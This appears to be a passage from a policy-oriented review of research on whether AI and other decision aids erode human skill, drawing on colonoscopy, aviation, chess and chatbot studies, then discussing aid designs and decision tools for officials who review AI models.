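If decision aids weaken judgement, unaided skill should fall once an aid becomes routine. To test this, researchers have to measure how well people work without the aid, both before they start using it and after it has become routine. Researchers also need a comparison group that never gets the aid, because unaided performance can change for other reasons.

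Suppose reviewers at one agency find 70 of every 100 flaws planted in a set of AI models. The agency then buys an AI tool, and a year later the reviewers find only 60 when working without it. If reviewers at a similar agency with no tool fell from 70 to 62 over the same year because newer flaws are harder to find, the tool accounts for only about 2 points of the 10-point drop. If they instead improved to 75, the tool lowered its users' score by about 15 points.

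Few studies come close to this standard. Most studies of working professionals lack the comparison group, and the experiments that have one usually last a single session.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance before and after the software became routine.

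The researchers measured the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, it was 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years' experience. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

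The patients before and after differed, though. The later group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not rule out other differences.

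They also had no record of withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Even skilled doctors find less when they hurry, as these doctors may have done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

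Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly worsen. Doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.43 after, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This objection is weak, because the number still fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as in the main result. The figure for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is more reassuring, since it stayed at about 0.06. But advanced adenomas are so rare that a fall of nearly half could have gone undetected.

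The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, and the drop among the 14 men was small enough to be chance. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. This often happens when a high rate over three months is partly luck, but that would not explain why the 19 doctors as a group did worse.

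On days with AI, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had AI. They may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, or heavier workloads or different patients may have lowered detection on every day, with or without AI. Comparing them with doctors at a few similar centres that never adopted the software could have shown which explanation was right.

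Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who expect the software to spot growths attend to other things, such as checking that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. Patients examined without AI are worse off either way, but doctors can go back to searching carefully sooner than they can regain a lost ability, which takes practice. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

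### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

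| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they seem to have kept almost none of the gain. Before adjustment, they appeared to have kept some of it, but their last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

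This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. The trial had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Doctors at that stage should be improving, so AI might have slowed their progress without causing a visible fall. The experienced doctors did not measurably benefit from the software, and people who get little from an aid may not rely on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error also means the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

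Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any harm may fade once people give up the aid. That would reassure an office that withdraws a tool permanently, but not one that uses it every day and loses it for an afternoon during a cyber-attack.

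A longer study at a Japanese centre, led by Taishi Okumura, also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years in which half of the examination rooms had AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others did not change. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), so its results depended less on a few individuals. But all of them had access to AI, and three years of ordinary practice could have produced the improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

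Trainees may even benefit from using an aid. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result that rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations. That description is fair, but the review treats the finding as the only direct evidence on the question and does not discuss the Norwegian trial. That trial and the Japanese study make the case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy weaker than the 2025 headlines implied. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team considered the studies too different in length, population and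 method to allow a definite conclusion.

### Airline pilots

Finding an adenoma mostly takes careful looking, but a pilot also has to work out what is happening and what to do about it. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, recognising failed instruments and deciding what came next. Margondai and colleagues call this the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

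Casner's team also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots' performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep such skills if they keep actively supervising the automation. If they are right, an aid does more harm when its user stops following the work than when she only stops doing it by hand.

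The study is limited evidence that pilots lost skill. It had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 before they got used to it, so some of them may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Researchers also disagree about whether manual skill survives. The Polish doctors' reply to van de Sande and colleagues cites a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying as well.

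The mental skills matter more for policy judgement. An official who reviews AI models has to remember which safeguards the testers tried to break, know what rival developers are about to release, and notice when an assessment doesn't fit with what else she knows. Her equivalent of steering by hand might be writing a clear memo. If she resembles Casner's pilots, her memos could stay as good as ever while she loses track of the situation they describe. Her superiors would see only the memos, so they might not notice.

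### Experiments with AI assistants

Experiments with chatbots and coding assistants have the comparison groups that the field studies lack. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported on 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learning an unfamiliar programming library. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, then tested everyone on the library without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs when supervising an AI that writes code. On average, using AI did not save a significant amount of time.

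In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong.

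| Unaided test | People in the analysis | Correct, after using AI | Correct, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. They recognised the flaw and repeated the experiment, adding a short test before anyone had the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference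 in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Even the smaller gap may reflect a difference in practice rather than a loss of skill, because people without the chatbot had just worked through 11 problems by themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, but they may have differed in other ways because participants chose how to use the chatbot.

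The researchers interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, and suggest that people used to instant answers find unaided work more tiresome. People may also have skipped because they were annoyed to lose a helper halfway through a task that paid the same however well they did. An official who must sign a decision has stronger reasons to keep going. She might still settle for a less thorough answer, which an experiment with a skip button cannot detect.

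A third team, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), used questions closer to an official's work. In *Borrowed or kept?*, they had people write a short essay on either whether cities should ban private cars from their centres or whether the working week should shrink to four days. One group had to adopt an AI's text with minimal changes, another had to write their own outline before consulting the AI, and a third worked without AI. Everyone then wrote a second essay, unaided, on the other question.

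Raters who did not know who had used AI scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. On the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never used it, a small difference. Those who had started from their own outline did not score lower than the no-AI group. The analysis covered 659 of the 900 people who began the study, and the researchers removed 69 people from the no-AI group because they appeared to have used AI. The result held when the researchers included all 900 and estimated the missing scores. Liu, Guo and colleagues decline to call the lower scores deskilling, because the second essay came only 15 to 20 minutes after the first. They also note that ordinary users are not told to copy the AI's text.

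None of these experiments followed people for even a day. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a separate trial in which students who had used AI for coursework still performed worse later, so the effect may sometimes last. Nobody can tell from a 15-minute session whether years of use would add up to a large loss, or whether people would adapt and the effect would stay small.

A 2025 study became better known than any of these experiments, though it is weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

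These results provide little evidence about skill. A person's brain may do less work whenever a tool does some of it, and people naturally remember less of a text they did not write. Only 18 participants came back for the session that bears on deskilling, in which chatbot users had to write unaided. Margondai and colleagues cite a published critique that found problems in the study's analysis and reporting, and they treat the findings as suggestive at most.

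### Calculators, satnavs and older adults

Calculators once prompted similar fears, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 analysis of 79 classroom studies and Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54. Both found that calculators generally improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills.

Some of that improvement was in aided performance. Ellington found clear gains when students could use calculators in the test as well as in lessons. When they couldn't use them in the test, the results were mixed, though she found no sign of harm. Hembree and Dessart found one group, average students aged about nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use. Teachers also went on teaching most of the students arithmetic in the usual way and making them practise. The studies are therefore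 good evidence that people can use a tool for years without losing the skill behind it if somebody keeps teaching that skill, but they do not show what happens in an office where nobody teaches it.

The evidence on satellite navigation is more worrying. In a study that Margondai and colleagues cite, people who habitually relied on it had worse spatial memory, and their memory declined faster over the following three years. The study did not assign people to use satellite navigation, so other differences between them may have contributed.

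The largest body of optimistic evidence concerns older adults. In 2025 Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 people and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. That counts against the idea that digital technology causes general mental decline. But people whose minds are already failing tend to stop using computers and phones, which would produce the same pattern even if the technology had no benefit. People can also get worse at diagnosing a fault or weighing up a policy without becoming cognitively impaired.

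Generative AI might still affect skill differently than calculators have because, as Margondai and colleagues suggest, it can compose people's thoughts for them. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, while one using a chatbot can paste in the whole question. The experiments offer some support, since the people who handed over the entire problem did worst afterwards. Margondai and her colleagues still consider this a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

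It also cannot be the whole explanation. The colonoscopy software only draws a box around something that might be a growth, and the doctor still does the reasoning. If the Polish doctors did get worse, an aid can weaken a skill merely by taking over the task of paying attention. So an agency should not assume that a simple alert is harmless just because its staff still do the thinking.

### How far this reaches policy makers

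None of these studies tested policy makers. The West Point exercise and Friedman's surveys of NATO officials tested each person only once, so they could not detect a change in skill over time.

The evidence applies best to the parts of an official's job that resemble the tasks researchers tested. Searching a model's safeguards for flaws is somewhat like searching a bowel for growths, and a reviewer who expects software to point out the flaws might search less carefully when it is unavailable. A recruit who learns to read safety reports with an AI assistant is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Randomised experiments support the concern that she might never acquire the skill. The evidence that her experienced colleagues will lose theirs is weaker, because the field studies disagree.

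There is least evidence about the judgements that matter most, such as whether to hold back a new model when nobody knows how dangerous it is. The essays on car bans and the four-day week are the closest to such decisions, but the writers were mostly students and young workers with no responsibility for the outcome. None of the experiments measured how well people weighed values or other people's interests.

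Officials could test whether they are losing skill themselves, but their ordinary work doesn't provide enough cases. Reliably detecting a fall in success from 30% to 25% takes roughly 1,250 cases before a tool is introduced and 1,250 after, and no office reviews that many new AI models. An office would have to give many people short practice cases with known flaws. It would also need to start before everybody has the tool, because after that it is too late to measure how well they worked before. An agency that gives a tool to half of its teams six months before the rest would have a comparison group for those six months, at little extra cost.

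## Can an aid be designed to teach?

In the fractions experiments, people who asked a chatbot for hints did better afterwards than people who asked for answers, but both groups had chosen how to use it themselves. Several teams have assigned the form of help at random, mostly to chess players, school pupils and people recruited online. Some of these teams also tested people after the help stopped.

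### Showing the move or flagging the moment

Chess suits this research because programs play far better than any human and can grade every move. In a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared action signals, which showed players the best move, with attention signals, which showed only that a position was critical and left players to find the move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played some games with action signals, some with attention signals and some with neither.

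Action signals improved the current move the most, but on the next moves, without help, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals, which warn players without giving an answer, improved the current move by less, but players also did better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help were better than none. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players got less out of them.

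Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the answer stopped trying and lost track of the game. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Laziness may not be the whole explanation, though. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a program's best move is best only if the player follows it up well. Suppose move A wins 90% of the time with perfect play afterwards, but 55% with this player's usual play. Move B wins 75% of the time with perfect play and 65% with the player's usual play. A program that assumes perfect play recommends A, which leaves the player in a position they can't handle. Narayanan and colleagues would recommend B. They tested their approach on simulated players,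 but the point carries over to policy. An AI tool might recommend a staged release with daily monitoring to an office that has nobody to do the monitoring, when a cruder plan would work better.

Either way, "afterwards" in this experiment meant the next few moves of the same game. Players can be briefly confused without becoming worse at the game, so the results are better evidence about concentration than about learning.

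### Twelve weeks with an answer button

Three of the same researchers also ran a longer experiment. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members, about half 18 or younger, who trained at home for 12 weeks. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the software, every student got alerts at critical positions. After the student moved, the software either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. One randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move before moving.

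The students with the button improved by 30%, and the students without it by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. The gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended. Students pressed the button sparingly at first but every three or four moves by the end, even though they told interviewers they knew it would hurt their learning. Strong players overused it too. Students who played chess for its own sake showed a little more restraint.

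Every group trained with alerts, and all the students also had their usual coaching. The experiment therefore shows that the button did harm, but not that the alerts taught anything that ordinary practice would not have. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may account for part of the gap. Their good intentions did not last, which suggests that an office that gives its staff an AI assistant is unlikely to do enough by advising them to think first and ask later if the answer is always one click away.

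### A chatbot that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested a similar idea on nearly a thousand secondary school pupils studying mathematics. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints rather than answers. A third group had only a textbook and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

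In practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those pupils (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

Suppose pupils without AI averaged 40 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam. By these percentages, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 91 and 40. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would think GPT Tutor had more than doubled pupils' skill. It prevented most of the harm seen with GPT Base, which is valuable, but it did not improve what pupils could do alone.

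GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in having the teachers' input as well as in giving hints, so the experiment cannot show which feature protected the pupils. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that pupils with GPT Base copied its wrong answers without understanding them and misjudged how much they had learned. Current models would get far fewer school problems wrong, but pupils who copied the correct answers would still miss the practice.

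### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach leaves the advice as it is and changes when people see it. It uses cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people stop and think, such as a checklist, or a rule that a doctor must exclude a second diagnosis before settling on the first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. In one version they decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In another they had to click to see the advice, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

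The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. In those cases, people who saw its advice immediately made the same mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. The forcing steps reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, compared with 27% for people with a forcing step and 8% for those who saw the advice immediately.

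Across all the cases, the forcing steps made no real difference. People using the AI got the whole answer right 33% of the time with the steps and 35% without them, compared with 17% for people with no AI. Forcing steps are therefore most useful where wrong advice does unusual harm. It is not known whether they also teach, because Buçinca and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards.

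The forcing steps added at most a modest delay, such as the 30-second wait. Average ratings of the systems with and without these steps were also close, although the loss of goodwill is often described as serious. On a five-point scale, people rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), while the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. However, people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

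### Explaining why one choice beats another

Most AI tools that explain their advice list the points in its favour. A contrastive explanation compares the advice with what the person would probably have chosen and covers only the differences. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, the AI recommended pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

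The researchers trained a model on other people's unaided answers to predict the likely human choice. The 628 participants did five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The last column of the table adjusts for how well they did at the start.

| Help with the 14 cases | Correct during those cases | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
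| Advice with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Advice contrasted with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Own choice first, then advice contrasted with it | 57% | 43% |

People who saw the AI's advice contrasted with the choice they were likely to make did as well with the AI as people who got ordinary explanations, and did better once the AI was removed. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a tool can give people an answer and still teach them something. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% from the AI groups but not from that group, which left more weak performers there.

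When people choose first, the tool can argue against their actual choice instead of a guess at it, but they did not learn measurably more this way. People whose own choices the AI had criticised also felt less competent and less in control, although they did not find the task more demanding. With every version, participants followed the AI 58 or 59% of the time when it was wrong, so none protected them from bad advice.

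The test came minutes after the practice and used the same seven exercises, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts. In four of the 14 practice cases, the AI also gave an explanation for a wrong answer. An official who reads a persuasive explanation of why safeguards will hold may learn it just as readily when it is wrong.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanations are still a way of persuading people to accept the machine's answer. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then offers evidence for and against that option and any others you raise. Miller wants decision aids to be like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI.

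A reviewer inclined to approve a model's release could ask such a tool for evidence that the model's safeguards will hold and evidence that they will fail, then ask for the evidence for and against delaying the release. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. Model review fits that description much better than choosing exercises does.

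Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. The measure is usually defined as

log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)].

If a jailbreak report would turn up 20% of the time when a model's safeguards are sound and 80% of the time when they are not, the ratio of these probabilities is one to four. Its logarithm is negative, so the report is evidence that the safeguards are unsound. In experiments, people who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations. They relied on the AI less, so they occasionally ignored it when it was right. The experiments tested decisions made with the tool's help, so they do not show that people learned from it.

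The approach takes more effort. At a talk, only three people in an audience of over 100 told Miller they would prefer Bluster, but people who admire Prudence may still want a quick answer at work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A new technology may also have no record to supply figures like the 20% and 80% in the example, in which case the tool would be presenting guesses as measurements. A reviewer can still use the evidence itself, provided she decides how much weight to give it.

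### Keeping the two answers apart

All these designs leave a person to decide how far to trust the AI, which people do badly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose removing that step. A person and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

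Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the arrangement gives the right answer with probability

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. In the third term, the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone.

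In practice, people often get the same cases wrong as the AI, so their mistakes are not independent. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and repeat offending. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person accepted the AI's answer in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. At these rates, the 83% in the example falls to about 80%, no better than the AI alone.

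Berger and colleagues' rule is still better than giving people advice. In the same data, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, though they resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Those rates give about 75% in the example. On average, the rule beat advice by 4.45 percentage points, and it did at least slightly better in all ten datasets.

The rule keeps people practising because every participant has to work out an answer from the evidence rather than just approving a recommendation. Each person also commits to an answer before the AI can influence her, so she still gets feedback on her own judgement. This argument rests on the design, because Berger and colleagues did not follow anyone's skill over time. People might also try less hard if they knew a colleague would settle the difficult cases.

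The rule mainly requires more staff time, since the first person saves none and a second was needed in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the data. A more serious drawback for officials is that when the AI was wrong, the rule was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice, and 17 points less often than people with no AI. The rule also accepts any mistake that the first person and the AI share, so an office that used it on dangerous technology would need to re-examine some of the cases where the first person and the AI agreed.

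### A procedure for a policy team

The following procedure is an inference from these experiments. None of them used policy makers, and nobody has tested the steps together.

1. Before opening the aid, each reviewer separately writes down a forecast as a probability, the date by which the answer will be known, and her main reasons.
2. She asks the aid what deserves more attention, then for the best evidence for and against her view. She asks for its own estimate last.
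3. She records her new probability and the fact or argument that changed it, or notes that nothing did.
4. When the answer is known, the team scores her first forecast, the aid's estimate and her final forecast, and discusses the worst misses.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Forcing steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice in the meal experiment, but deciding first didn't in the exercise experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the AI was more persuasive there because it criticized the person's own choice. This is one reason the reviewer asks for evidence on both sides in the second step, rather than a critique. Even if deciding first taught people nothing, the team would need the first forecast to measure her unaided skill.

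The fourth step concentrates on misses because people tend to review their successes when they choose for themselves. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 users of an online chess platform and found that players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. A bad forecasting score can be bad luck, though, so the team should check whether the reviewer's reasoning was poor before telling her to change it.

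The table shows how the record might look for one reviewer, using invented figures.

| Question | First forecast | Aid's estimate | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone publish a working jailbreak within 30 days? | 40% | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| Will a rival release a similar model within 90 days? | 70% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| Will the developer repair a known flaw within 14 days? | 80% | 40% | 70% | No |
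| Will criminals use the model against a hospital within six months? | 20% | 10% | 10% | No |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | |

Consulting the aid improved her forecasts, but adopting its estimates outright would have improved them more. Four questions are far too few to establish a pattern, but if this one held over a hundred, she would have good reason to move further towards the aid's estimates on questions of this kind. Over several years, she could also use the first column to check whether her unaided forecasts were getting worse relative to her colleagues' on the same questions.

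If each question took 15 minutes to record, ten would take a reviewer two and a half hours of a 30-day review. Staff goodwill may be harder to find than the time. The chess students' experience suggests that the office should keep the aid closed until the first forecast is on file, and some staff will resent that. The office should make an exception for emergencies. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction, not a prompt to reflect.

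The record is useful even for decisions that nobody can score, such as whether to delay a release. Suppose a reviewer's first notes are mostly about hospitals, and after an hour with the aid they are mostly about staying ahead of foreign competitors. She may have learned something, or the aid may have changed what she cares about without giving her a reason. Her colleagues can compare the two sets of notes and ask her which happened.

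## Analytic tools for risks that have no track record

Scoring judgements helps only once outcomes are known, and some of the outcomes that worry officials most have never happened. There are no past AI catastrophes to fit a formula to, and officials cannot train their intuition without feedback. Analytic tools cannot supply the missing evidence, but they can help people see which of their assumptions a decision depends on.

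### Cost-benefit analysis

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst puts a value, usually in money, on each option's good and bad effects and recommends the option with the highest total. If the effects are uncertain, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected value.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology, delay it for a year or ban it. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each choice in three possible futures. In the mild future hardly anyone misuses the technology, and in the severe one criminals do enormous damage with it. A delay gives defenders time to prepare.

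| Option | Mild future | Moderate future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 30 | 5 | −100 |
| Delay | 25 | 10 | −20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, allowing the technology has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = 9.5. Delay scores 16 and a ban scores 0, so the analyst recommends delay. If the severe future instead has a probability of 1% and the mild one 69%, allowing the technology scores 21.2 and delay about 20, so the analyst recommends allowing it. When a technology has no track record, nobody can show whether 10% or 1% is the better figure.

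An analyst can partly avoid this problem by working backwards. If the moderate future stays at 30%, delay is the best choice whenever the chance of the severe future lies between about 2.4% and 46%. Two officials who put it at 5% and 40% can therefore agree to delay without settling which of them is right. But they will still have no agreed choice if a third official says 1%, or if they cannot agree whether the loss in the severe future would be 100 or 10,000.

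Ramesh and Howlett point out in *Inferential reasoning and abductive approaches to policy analysis under uncertainty* that tools like this assume fairly stable conditions, in which analysts can gather reliable evidence and define the problem clearly. They argue that problems such as climate change and pandemics often don't meet these conditions, because people disagree about values as well as facts.

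### A regret table

Some decision rules need no probabilities. One uses regret, the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would yield there. In the severe future, a ban is the best choice and yields 0, while allowing the technology yields −100, so allowing it has a regret of 100.

| Option | Mild future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
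| Allow | 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Delay | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is delay. Suppose a colleague thinks defenders would waste much of the extra year, so delay would yield −35 in the severe future instead of −20. Delay's largest regret would then be 35, and the rule would select the ban, whose largest regret is 30.

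The official has avoided estimating any probabilities, but she has had to judge how much damage a delay would prevent, and she has no past case to base that on either. She also used judgement in choosing which futures to list. If she struck out the severe future as far-fetched, allowing and delaying the technology would tie, each with a largest regret of 5.

She also chose the rule for comparing the options. A more cautious official might compare them by their worst outcomes, which are −100, −20 and 0, and ban the technology. That official would ban it even if allowing it brought a benefit of 3,000 in the mild future. The colleague's objection would make little difference under cost-benefit analysis. With a 10% chance of the severe future, changing −20 to −35 lowers the expected value of delay from 16 to 14.5, which is still well ahead of the other options.

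More strangely, adding a losing option can change which option wins under the regret rule. For example, we can return to the original figures and add an emergency defence programme that yields −10, −5 and 15 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 40, so it loses. But it raises the best possible result in the severe future from 0 to 15, which raises delay's largest regret to 35. The ban's largest regret is still 30, so the ban now wins. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing any figures for the existing options.

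### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, which uses computers to examine hundreds or thousands of possible futures, too many to work through by hand. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual method, which they call predict-then-act, where people first agree on a best estimate of the future and then look for the best response to it. They may argue endlessly about the estimate, or agree on one that turns out to be wrong.

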